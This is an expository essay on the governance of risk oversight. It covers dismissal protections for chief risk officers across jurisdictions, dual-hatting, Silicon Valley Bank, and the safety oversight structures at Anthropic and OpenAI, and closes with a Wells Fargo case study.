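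Much of the testimony also comes from people who had lost their jobs or had reputations to protect. Vanasek and Cathcart had a strong reason to show that they had tried to stop what happened. Their accounts may still be true, but notes made before a bank failed deserve more weight. The FSA recorded Smith's criticisms of HBOS in March 2005, when almost everybody thought the bank was a success. It also recorded that she might be bitter about losing the top job, which she might have left out of her own account.

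Comparing parts of the same company avoids some of these difficulties. Hickman, the last of the three HBOS risk directors, said that his function challenged the retail division much more effectively than the corporate division, where many of the worst loans were. This suggests the risk function's influence mattered. But retail lending was also easier to check, because it consisted of many similar loans with a long history of data, and it might have done better even with a weak risk function.

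A fair comparison would start with a list of banks from before the crisis, such as the hundred largest in 2004, so that it included both survivors and failures. Researchers would need documents from those years showing who attended which meetings, how often each bank raised its risk limits, what warnings the risk staff gave and why the head of risk left. The people reading these documents shouldn't know which banks later failed, or they might see sidelining wherever they expected it. The researchers would also have to compare banks that were growing at similar speeds, because fast growth can cause both losses and quarrels with the risk staff.

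The statistical studies of American banks described earlier include some that survived the crisis, but they mostly measure visible features such as titles, pay and committee meetings. These can all stay the same when a risk officer is sidelined. In 2007, Washington Mutual had a chief risk officer and a system of board reports, but its executives were starting to leave him out of meetings.

Supervisors could make a better comparison because they can see the private records of banks that survived, but their own files may be incomplete. The FSA's notes on its meetings with HBOS got worse between mid-2006 and early 2007, and the FCA and PRA found it difficult to tell how far FSA staff had challenged the bank in those months.

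## Rules that protect heads of risk from dismissal

Ronald Cathcart, head of risk at Washington Mutual, and David Andrukonis, head of risk at Freddie Mac, were each fired by the chief executive whose plans they had questioned. Removal protections are rules that limit who may dismiss a head of risk, on what grounds and with what notice. Bank regulators wrote most of their removal protections after the 2007–2008 crisis.

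A rule that the chief executive needs someone else's agreement to dismiss the head of risk can be useful even if it never stops a dismissal. Under such a rule, the head of risk described earlier, who earns 700,000 euros and could get only 400,000 elsewhere, can be blunter in her reports with less fear of losing her job.

### Six grades of protection

Suppose a chief executive wants to get rid of a head of risk who is blocking a deal worth 50 million euros in profit. The table lists six protections the head of risk might have, roughly from weakest to strongest.

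| Protection | What the chief executive has to do | Who bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the board | Tell the directors | The chief executive, who may face an awkward question |
| Board approval | Persuade a majority of the directors | The chief executive, who uses up some of their trust, and the directors, who share the blame if she was right |
| Public disclosure | Announce that she has gone | The company, which has to answer investors and journalists, and the officer, whose reputation may suffer |
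| Notice to the regulator with reasons | Give an account that the regulator can check | The company, which may face an inspection, and whoever signed the account if it is false |
| Regulator's consent | Wait for an outsider's permission | The company, which loses time, and the regulator, which shares responsibility for the decision |
| Dismissal only for cause | Prove misconduct or a similar ground if she sues | The company, which may have to pay her or keep her |

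Which rule best protects a head of risk can depend on the people involved. A supervisor who calls the morning after a dismissal to ask for the file may deter a chief executive more than a board that always agrees with him.

How well the last grade protects a head of risk depends on what a court orders when the bank dismisses her without good cause. If the court orders two years' salary, the bank can remove her for 1.4 million euros and go ahead with a deal worth 50 million. Reinstatement protects her much more, although she then has to work with people who tried to get rid of her.

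Regulators have a reason to avoid having to consent to dismissals. If they approve one, they can hardly criticise it later, and if they refuse, they will share the blame for whatever the officer does next. None of the bank rules described below requires the regulator's consent. In France, however, an employer needs a labour inspector's authorisation to dismiss an occupational physician, a doctor who checks whether work is harming the employer's staff.

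### Banks

Most bank rules that protect heads of risk from dismissal rely on board approval. Under the Basel principles of July 2015, the board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of the chief risk officer (CRO). The Basel Committee's current text adds that the bank should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Under the same paragraph, the board or risk committee should also approve the CRO's pay and budget. Together, these measures would protect a CRO quite well, but each country decides how far to apply them.

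European Union law is binding but narrower. Article 76(5) of the Capital Requirements Directive, adopted in 2013, barred banks from removing the head of risk without prior approval from the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors in their role overseeing the executives. A 2024 amendment, in the text published by the Council of the EU, moved this rule to Article 76(6) and extended it to the heads of compliance and internal audit. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) gave member states until 10 January 2026 to write the main changes into national law. Article 76(6) doesn't limit the grounds for removal or require the bank to publicize it or notify the supervisor, so the board's approval is enough under this rule.

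In Britain, the FCA's *SYSC 21 Risk control* says in guidance that a firm should not remove its CRO without the board's approval. It expects this kind of arrangement mainly at large banks and insurers. For banks, it suggests that in many cases a majority of the non-executive directors should also have to agree. On a board of twelve with five executives, a chief executive backed by the other executives needs only two of the seven non-executives to win a board vote. If a majority of the non-executives must also agree, he needs four. The FCA suggests the same vote for any other disciplinary action against the CRO, which matters because a formal warning can intimidate her even if she keeps her job.

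British regulators must approve a CRO's appointment but not her removal. The firm must tell them when she leaves, using Form C. It must also report disciplinary action for breaches of the regulators' conduct rules. RegAlert's *PS16/6* says this duty remained when the government dropped a wider one to report known or suspected breaches. Because the firm fills in the form, it can describe a forced departure as a resignation, and the regulator then learns little unless it also talks to her.

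A 2017 circular from the Reserve Bank of India adds a requirement that banks appoint the CRO for a fixed term. A bank may transfer or remove the CRO early only with the board's approval and must report the change to the Reserve Bank. A listed bank must also tell the stock exchanges about any change of CRO. Because the circular covers transfers, a bank can't avoid seeking approval by moving the CRO to another senior job. But the circular sets no minimum term, and a CRO whose term is about to end may be as anxious to please as one with no protection.

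The Reserve Bank of India proposed changes in June 2026 in *RBI invites comments on Harmonisation and Consolidation of Instructions* (2026). Under the terms summarised in Hello Banker's *RBI releases guidelines for appointment of the CRO, CCO, HIA in Banks*, heads of risk, compliance and internal audit would ordinarily serve at least three years. A bank would have to report a chief risk officer's early removal, with reasons, within five working days. For the heads of compliance and internal audit, it would have to tell the Reserve Bank at least five working days before an early exit. The changes are planned to start on 1 January 2027, according to CAalley's *RBI consolidates governance norms for risk, compliance and audit functions* (2026).

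A supervisor who learns of a dismissal five days before it happens can question the head of risk while she still has her files, her staff and a reason to talk. If notice comes five days afterwards, the head of risk may already have signed a settlement.

An earlier Indian rule came closer to allowing dismissal only for cause. ABCAUS's *RBI Guidelines for Compliance functions in banks* says a bank could remove its chief compliance officer early only in "exceptional circumstances", with the board's explicit prior approval and after a transparent internal procedure. But the bank itself decided which circumstances were exceptional. Of these conditions, Hello Banker lists only board approval in the 2026 proposals, so compliance chiefs may lose a little protection, although the reform generally adds to it.

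### American investment funds

The Federal Reserve's rule on risk committees at the largest American banks has no clause on removing the chief risk officer. Rule 38a-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003, gives the chief compliance officer of an American mutual fund more protection against dismissal.

A mutual fund usually has no staff of its own. An outside company, the adviser, manages its investments and often employs its compliance chief, so she checks her own employer. Under Rule 38a-1, only the fund's board can remove her, and a majority of the independent directors must agree. They must approve her appointment and pay, and meet her at least once a year without the adviser present. The rule also forbids the adviser's staff from coercing or misleading her.

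This rule covers pay, access and pressure as well as dismissal, which few of the bank rules do in one place. But it protects the officer's role at the fund, not her job at the adviser. The adviser can still pass her over for promotion or take away any other work she does there.

### A data protection officer at Leistritz

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal data. Under Article 38(3), an organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing this job.

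That rule depends on the motive for the dismissal. Employers seldom write down that they dismissed someone for doing her job well, and they control most of the documents that could prove it.

In January 2018 the German engineering company Leistritz appointed a lawyer, called LH in the court papers, as head of legal affairs, and in February as data protection officer. In July it gave LH notice, saying that it was restructuring and outsourcing both its legal advice and its data protection work. Under the GDPR alone, LH would probably have had to show that this reason was a pretext.

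German law protects data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does. While an officer holds the post, and for a year afterwards, the employer can end the employment only for a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. Outsourcing a department doesn't meet that test, so the lower German courts held the dismissal invalid. The Federal Labour Court then asked the European Court of Justice whether a country may give officers this stronger protection.

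In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law may restrict the dismissal of data protection officers, even for reasons unrelated to their work, as long as it doesn't undermine the aims of the GDPR. A law would undermine those aims if it stopped an employer from dismissing an officer who no longer had the professional qualities for the job or didn't do it properly.

Under the German approach, the employer's motive doesn't matter, so an officer doesn't have to prove a pretext. But the rule also restricts honest employers. LH had been data protection officer for less than six months, and Leistritz may have had an ordinary business reason for outsourcing the work, but it still could not end the contract with normal notice.

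### The inspectors general dismissed in 2025

Inspectors general audit and investigate American federal departments from inside, much as internal auditors do in a company. The president can remove those he appoints without proving fault, but he has to give both houses of Congress his reasons in writing at least 30 days beforehand. In 2022 Congress began requiring detailed reasons specific to each case.

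On 24 January 2025, four days after President Trump took office, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". It had not notified Congress. The Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee and its senior Democrat wrote to the president asking for the reasons the law required. Eight of the inspectors general sued.

In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the president had obviously broken the law by dismissing inspectors general without proper notice to Congress, but she declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, so they hadn't shown the irreparable harm that such an order requires.

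A rule that only delays a dismissal may therefore do little unless the recipient of the notice uses the time to act. Congress could have held hearings or withheld money, but a letter from two senators did not get anyone reinstated.

A bank that ignored its own removal rule might face worse consequences than the White House did, because its supervisor can inspect it, fine it and refuse to approve the successor. Presidents also claim a constitutional power to remove officials, and chief executives have no comparable power. The case is most relevant to companies whose protections exist only in their own policies. A chief executive who wants to dismiss the officer may also be able to change the policy, and it may be unclear whether anyone could go to court over the dismissal.

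### Ways round a protection

A chief executive who can't easily dismiss the head of risk can abolish her post instead. He might merge risk with compliance and give the combined job to somebody else, or outsource the work, as Leistritz did. HBOS called Moore's departure a redundancy. A rule that covers only dismissal may not apply in such cases. The German courts looked at the effect on the officer regardless of what the employer called the change, and the Indian circular partly does the same by covering transfers. A rule could also treat any large cut in her duties as a removal.

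Cutting the head of risk's budget is slower than dismissing her but leaves no single event to report. If a rule requires board approval for any cut of 10% or more, a chief executive can cut the budget by 9% a year for four years, a total of 31% (1 − 0.91⁴), without asking the board. Requiring the board to approve the whole budget every year, as the Basel Committee recommends, closes that gap if the directors compare each budget with earlier years and ask the head of risk what she can no longer do.

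Most of these rules protect only the head of risk, so a chief executive may still be able to move her best deputies to other departments, leaving her in a secure post without the people she needs to do the work.

A paid exit is harder to stop because she agrees to it. A payment of 900,000 euros would make up for three years at the lower salary she could earn elsewhere, and many people in her position would take it, especially if they were tired of arguing. The payment is less than 2% of the profit on the deal she was blocking. Rules that apply only when a bank removes its CRO may not cover her resignation. The exit agreement may also forbid her to discuss the bank.

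Regulators limit how far a settlement can silence a dismissed head of risk. In Britain, a settlement between a firm and a worker must make clear that it doesn't prevent legally protected whistleblowing. American securities rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. So she can usually still talk to the regulator, but she may not be able to warn her successor, a journalist or the public, and many of her concerns may not amount to a breach of any law.

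The wording of a disclosure rule affects which departures it covers. The Indian circular requires listed banks to report any change of CRO, so it covers resignations. The Basel text applies if the CRO "is removed", so a bank could argue that she left by choice. It also has the supervisor hear the reasons from the bank. A private meeting between the supervisor and every departing head of risk, whatever the official reason for leaving, would require few resources and be hard to avoid. Because every departing head of risk would have one, the meeting itself would reveal nothing about her.

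### Does protection keep poor officers in place?

Chief executives are sometimes right to want a new head of risk, because the current one may be lazy, incompetent or unable to work with colleagues. A captured head of risk also does more harm if she is protected from dismissal, because she can keep approving bad deals after the board discovers the problem.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that across a hundred banks, chief executives want to dismiss ten poor heads of risk and ten good ones. If a board has to approve the dismissals and judges four in five cases correctly, it approves the dismissal of eight poor heads of risk and two good ones. A court that demands proof of serious fault approves the dismissal of three poor ones and no good ones.

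| Protection | Poor officers dismissed | Good officers dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Approval by a board that judges well | 8 | 2 |
| Dismissal only for cause | 3 | 0 |

Requiring board approval for dismissal saves eight good officers and keeps only two poor ones. Allowing dismissal only for cause saves two more good officers but keeps five more poor ones, so the stricter rule is worthwhile only if losing a good officer does more than two and a half times as much harm as keeping a poor one. If boards just follow their chief executives, however, board approval achieves nothing, and moving to dismissal for cause saves ten good officers while keeping seven poor ones, which looks much more worthwhile. The case for strong protection therefore depends on how weak the board is, which a company is badly placed to judge about itself.

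The objection has little force against most of the bank rules, since a European board can vote to dismiss a poor head of risk at any time. Under the incoming European standards that PwC Legal describes, supervisors will also assess whether the heads of control functions are suitable, normally within four months, and can require a bank to remove one who isn't. If the head of risk has a fixed term, the board can let it end without having to prove anything.

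The objection is strongest against rules like Germany's, under which ordinary poor performance may not be enough to justify dismissal. The Court of Justice requires that an employer be able to dismiss an officer who lacks the qualities for the job or doesn't do it properly. That is a sensible limit on any company's promise to dismiss only for cause. Someone independent then has to decide whether the officer did the job badly, because otherwise the chief executive could call any unwelcome objection incompetence.

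### No direct evidence on the effect

No published study appears to measure whether removal protection makes heads of risk more candid or their companies safer. The Risk Management Index that Ellul and Yerramilli built for American banks doesn't include such protection. The arguments for it rest on cases, on the bargaining models and on the fact that people with power over an auditor use that power.

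The effect of these rules would be difficult to measure. A fall in dismissals could mean that chief executives were leaving good officers alone or that they were unable to remove poor ones. The main benefit is that officers don't soften their reports, which leaves no record. Regulators also tend to apply a rule to every large bank on the same day, so there is no comparison group.

The European amendment may offer a better chance to test whether this protection works. Heads of risk already had it, but it is new for many heads of compliance and internal audit. Researchers could compare how often each group left before and after their country applied the change. If departures fell among compliance and audit heads but not among heads of risk, the rule would probably be responsible. Supervisors could also compare the severity of these officers' reports over the same years, since they have access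 to both the reports and the departure records.

The closest evidence concerns central bank governors, whom many countries protect from dismissal so that politicians can't force them to cut interest rates. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared governors' legal independence with how often countries replaced them. In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where governors changed often. High inflation may itself have led to some governors losing their jobs. Even so, the result suggests that assessing how secure a bank's head of risk is should include finding out how long the last few stayed and why they left, as well as reading the rule.

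## Oversight roles held by founders and business executives

A rule against dismissal protects a head of risk from other people, but it doesn't remove her own reasons to be lenient with the business. She has many such reasons if she also helps run it. Some companies give an oversight post to someone in that position, and others leave the post empty.

Dual-hatting is when one person holds both an oversight role and a role subject to that oversight. If a head of research decides how to train a model and later, as safety officer, signs the report on whether it is safe, she is reviewing her own work. Suppose instead that the safety officer is a chief operating officer who took no part in the training but has promised the model to customers by October. That promise competes with his oversight job, and he may want a clean report as much as she does.

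The head of research can step aside from that one report and still judge models that other people trained. The chief operating officer would have to step aside from every release, so he can only remove the conflict of interest by giving up one of his jobs.

An empty post can have a similar effect, because the chief executive or another busy manager takes over the duties, or nobody does.

### Silicon Valley Bank

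Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Its chief risk officer had stepped down in late April 2022, and the bank took about eight months to replace her. In those months the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from under 0.5% to over 4%. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. By the end of 2022 it had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its total equity.

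The vacancy doesn't explain how the bank got into this position. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure found that the bank had breached its own long-term interest rate limits on and off since 2017, when it did have a CRO. In April 2022, managers responded to a breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank still held the same bonds.

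For the rest of the year, the bank had no senior executive whose main job was to challenge decisions like that one. The cases of HBOS and Washington Mutual suggest that the other executives might have ignored one anyway.

The American rule for large banks sets no deadline for filling a CRO vacancy. A bank may need months to find a good candidate, but it could still name an acting CRO on the first day, relieve that person of any business duties and tell its supervisor who holds the role.

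### Where European privacy law draws the line

Under the GDPR, a data protection officer may have other duties as long as they don't create a conflict of interests. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities list jobs that usually conflict with the role, including chief executive, finance chief and head of marketing, human resources or IT.

X-FAB Dresden, a German chip maker, had a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer in 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, and he sued. In February 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a conflict exists if the officer's other duties would have him determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data. It left national courts to apply that test case by case. Germany's Federal Labour Court then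 decided that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with the role, because the council decides which employee data it needs and why. A conflict can therefore exist under this test even when the officer's other role has no profit motive.

In April 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined a company 50,000 euros because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. Press reports identified the company as Proximus, a telecoms operator. His other jobs were also oversight jobs, but they still created a conflict of interest, because a department head decides how the department uses personal data, and as data protection officer he would have had to check his own decisions. A company therefore can't avoid conflicts by giving all its oversight posts to one trusted person.

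By analogy with data protection officers, an AI company's safety officer would have a conflict of interest if she also decided which models to build and how. That would rule out a chief executive or chief science officer from the role. The analogy isn't exact, because data protection officers only advise management, while some AI safety officers approve releases themselves.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

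In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over with the October 2024 policy update.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July doesn't name the current holder of the post. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewritten policy by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capability. That suggests Kaplan still held the post after the rewrite in February 2026.

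The policy gives the officer six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving decisions to develop or release models, based on the risk assessments
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it devotes enough resources to it
- receiving and dealing with reports that somebody has broken it
- deciding what it means when it is unclear

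At a bank, the board, the CRO and internal audit would divide these duties. The Responsible Scaling Officer does part of each job. If he is also chief science officer, he helps direct the research that the policy is meant to restrain.

Anthropic's policy addresses part of the conflict. Staff can raise a breach with at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer himself must go to at least one board member. But the policy doesn't bar founders on the board from receiving those complaints, and it has no rules on who appoints the officer, who can remove him or how long he serves.

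In-house experts at Anthropic write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders described below. Since the reports mainly cover models already released, the directors may be reading about a risk the company has already taken.

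Requiring a second approval adds protection only if the two approvers might disagree. Suppose each would object to 70% of dangerous releases, and one objection is enough to stop a release. If they judge independently, at least one will object to 91% of dangerous releases (1 − 0.3²). If they always agree, the figure stays at 70%. Kaplan co-founded the company with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, so their judgments probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The policy doesn't specify what happens when they disagree.

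In its review of its first year under the policy, the company judged its own compliance. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. These decisions may well have been sensible, and few companies publish such lapses at all, but a lender who missed a limit, declared the breach harmless and then proposed a looser limit would expect questions from the second line.

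### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. The committee's job was to review the safety of work that he directed. He left that September, when it became an oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes a committee above them that can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee has this power under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025.

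| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts, with comments from colleagues | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or his delegate |
| Who can stop them | The board and the trust, whose approval is needed when the case rests heavily on comparisons with competitors | Safety and Security Committee, for any release |
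| Deciders' other jobs | Running the company; directing its technology or science | Running the company |

Both chief executives answer for revenue as well as safety, which gives them competing goals. OpenAI has the clearer remedy on paper, because its committee can step in without waiting for a particular kind of argument. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company and owns 26% of it.

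However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. As overseers, they may need to stop a product they have just approved as company directors. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined in September 2026 and also observes the commercial board without a vote. Neither man therefore has to vote on the business plan he may need to interrupt. But directors who are further from the business depend more on its managers for information.

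### The trust above Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. A Reuters report in The Standard says two of those three are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. She is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, so she belongs to the management that her board oversees.

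A trustee can also lose independence by moving into management. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He didn't hold both jobs at once, but he probably discussed the new one while he was still a trustee, when he had a say in choosing most of the directors who oversee the executives hiring him. Nothing suggests that this influenced him, and Anthropic may simply have wanted someone it knew and trusted.

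The move does show other trustees that a job in management is possible. Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, while The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's second-highest-paid executive, made $16.4 million in 2025. Requiring trustees to wait at least two years after leaving the trust before taking any paid job at the company would make such a move less tempting.

Cuéllar's departure also left the trust with three members instead of its usual five. If the trustees decide by majority, two people could choose four directors.

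### The case for founders

An overseer can fail because she doesn't recognise a danger, can't stop it or doesn't want to. Supporters of founders as overseers can argue that founders avoid all three failures because they know the systems, nobody can overrule them and they care about the mission. If all of that were true, a separate overseer would add little except delay.

Founders know the systems. Kaplan and McCandlish co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power. Few professional risk managers could follow their reasoning, let alone find a mistake in it. But the auditors in Moore and colleagues' first experiment were experts too, and their answers still leaned towards their supposed client. Founders may also find it harder than newcomers would to doubt a method they helped invent.

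Founders are not the only people who understand the technology. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment shows that a company can find an overseer who understands the technology, has no executive job there and is willing to criticise the company in public. A company may struggle to find many such people, and a part-time director can't replace a full-time officer, although a full-time chief science officer also has little spare time for oversight.

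It is partly true that nobody can overrule Anthropic's founders. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote them on most matters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says these shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. The founders can therefore accept a costly delay without fearing that investors will replace them, which a hired chief risk officer at a bank can't do.

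A founder who serves as safety officer has much less power than the founders do as a group. He has one vote in seven in their joint company, so four of the others can outvote him. He can also lose that vote if he leaves Anthropic, so he has more to lose by resigning in protest than an ordinary safety officer does.

The founders also face pressures that no voting rule can remove. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 16.3 billion dollars. At that rate the commitments equal about 25 years of revenue, although revenue had grown more than thirteenfold in a year. Commitments this large give the company a strong reason to release its next model on time.

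A founder's power helps oversight only when the founder is right, because the same protection keeps anyone else from correcting the founder's mistakes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with employees, to overrule the trust. OpenAI's board used its legal power over a founder when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within four days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety, led to the dismissal, but the episode still shows that a founder can be hard to overrule even when the rules allow it.

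The founders' concern for the mission is the hardest premise to test, but there is evidence for it. The Standard reports that Anthropic has limited access to a model that was particularly good at cyberattacks and chosen not to develop image and video generators, and that its founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. Amodei announced in November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

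But concern for the mission doesn't always lead to caution. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a responsible company can pull others towards safer practices, and does so better when it leads. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy, that if one developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections might set the pace.

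Suppose a founder thinks a two-month delay would avoid a 1% chance of a serious accident with his own model, but that losing the lead would raise the chance of an accident at a careless competitor by 2 percentage points. He releases the model and sincerely believes he has made the world safer. If the increase is really 0.5 points, he has made it more dangerous. Nobody can measure that increase well, and his company earns more money if he overestimates it.

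Anthropic seems to recognise this danger, because its policy requires approval from the board and the trust when such comparisons play a major role in a decision to go ahead. This moves the decision away from the founders when they are most likely to deceive themselves. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role was major. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, they can choose whether to ask for approval.

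The six-week delay is weak evidence about oversight. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone decides when the safety work is finished. The author still believes that something was postponed, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even if the delay cost Anthropic a great deal, its chief executive announced it himself, so it doesn't show what would happen if the Responsible Scaling Officer wanted a delay and the chief executive didn't.

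## Risk staff inside business units or apart from them

Embedding means placing risk staff inside the business units they oversee. These staff may have no business duties themselves, but they work every day among people who do. A bank might seat a risk officer on the lending floor, and an AI developer might put a safety researcher on the team training its next model.

A risk officer who works inside a lending unit learns things that no report would tell her. The lenders ask her opinion early in a deal, when changing it takes an afternoon's work and doesn't break a promise to a customer. But she depends on them for information, and if she blocks one deal, they may not mention the next. She also has to keep working alongside them. After a few years she probably shares their view of which risks matter.

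Where risk staff work is separate from whom they report to. They can work on the lending floor while the chief risk officer hires them, sets their pay and writes their appraisals, or they can work across town and report to the head of lending. Companies often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

### Wells Fargo's risk officer for the branches

The American bank Wells Fargo used to put most of its risk staff in the business units, where they answered to the heads of those units. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors published after a scandal over unauthorised accounts, describes the results. The law firm that helped the directors interviewed 100 people and searched 35 million documents.

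Managers favored the arrangement because they thought that people close to the customer made better decisions and that a business should manage the risks it created. They also believed this approach had helped the bank come through the 2008 crisis fairly well. Their motto for the heads of units was "run it like you own it".

The largest unit, the Community Bank, ran the branches. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, wanted the number of products sold to grow every year, and her managers set goals that they expected only half the regions to meet. They ranked staff by sales, and many feared for their jobs if they fell behind. Some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, or moved a customer's money between accounts so that a new one looked used. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit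 accounts that customers may not have authorised.

Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's group risk officer from 2004 to 2016, reported to Tolstedt. She also had a weaker second reporting line, called a "dotted line", to the bank's chief operational risk officer and, from autumn 2013, to its chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. Loughlin couldn't order a business to change anything. He could try to persuade Tolstedt, or take the problem to the chief executive or the board.

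In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic. He asked the Community Bank to explain itself to the bank's senior management risk committee, and it sent a presentation full of jargon. He also spoke at a meeting of Stevens's regional presidents. Tolstedt then phoned Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin and "toe the line". Loughlin called the instruction ridiculous, but he had no power over Tolstedt.

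Embedded risk staff are supposed to bring early news of problems in the business. At Wells Fargo, the chief risk officer heard it from the head of the West Coast branches instead. Several witnesses said the unit's own risk officer, Russ Anderson, was "running interference" for Tolstedt, and the directors found emails that support them. Russ Anderson told the head of internal investigations that his reporting made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". When central risk staff wanted a presentation to describe the current state of the problem, she preferred to describe it aloud because regulators would read the slides.

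In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the whole Community Bank had dismissed for sales violations. Russ Anderson challenged the investigators' figures, and the paper that reached the committee mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the total, which was 1,327 for 2014 alone. The directors, who dismissed her in February 2017, do credit her with improving the systems that detected misconduct.

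Russ Anderson denies the charges against her. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she argues that 5,300 dismissals in five years is less than one per branch per year, and that other banks had the same problem. The arithmetic is right, since the bank had about 6,000 branches and dismissed roughly 1,000 people a year. But the figure covers only people the bank caught, and the article also reports that executives took steps that reduced how many people the bank flagged.

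She also said she still has "a great deal of respect" for Tolstedt. She had worked in the retail business since before Tolstedt ran it, and she may well have believed most of what she told Loughlin. If so, rewarding her more for honesty would have changed little.

### What the central staff missed

The directors concluded that a strong central risk function manages risk best. Their findings support this less firmly than the directors suggest, because staff who didn't answer to Tolstedt also missed the problem.

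The chief operational risk officer knew that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for sales violations, and she thought the number low for a business of that size. Loughlin was surprised and concerned when he heard the same figure in April 2014, but by December he was telling the chair of the board's risk committee that there was a "good story" to tell. In February 2015 the bank lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium, and three months later the city attorney of Los Angeles sued the bank.

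The law department saw the dismissals mainly as a source of lawsuits, which were cheap to settle. Internal auditors largely found the controls effective and didn't think it was their job to ask why so many people broke the rules. Almost everyone assumed that customers had lost no money. A central reporting line would have given these people more information from the branches, but several of them weren't worried even though they already had enough information to be.

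The directors were also investigating a failure that had happened under their own oversight. They listed three things the board should have done better, including centralising sooner. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that they had achieved none of their aims, which were to find the root causes, identify solutions and restore trust. The board had some reason to prefer an explanation based on the bank's structure, since that structure dated from a 1998 merger and few people still at the bank had designed it.

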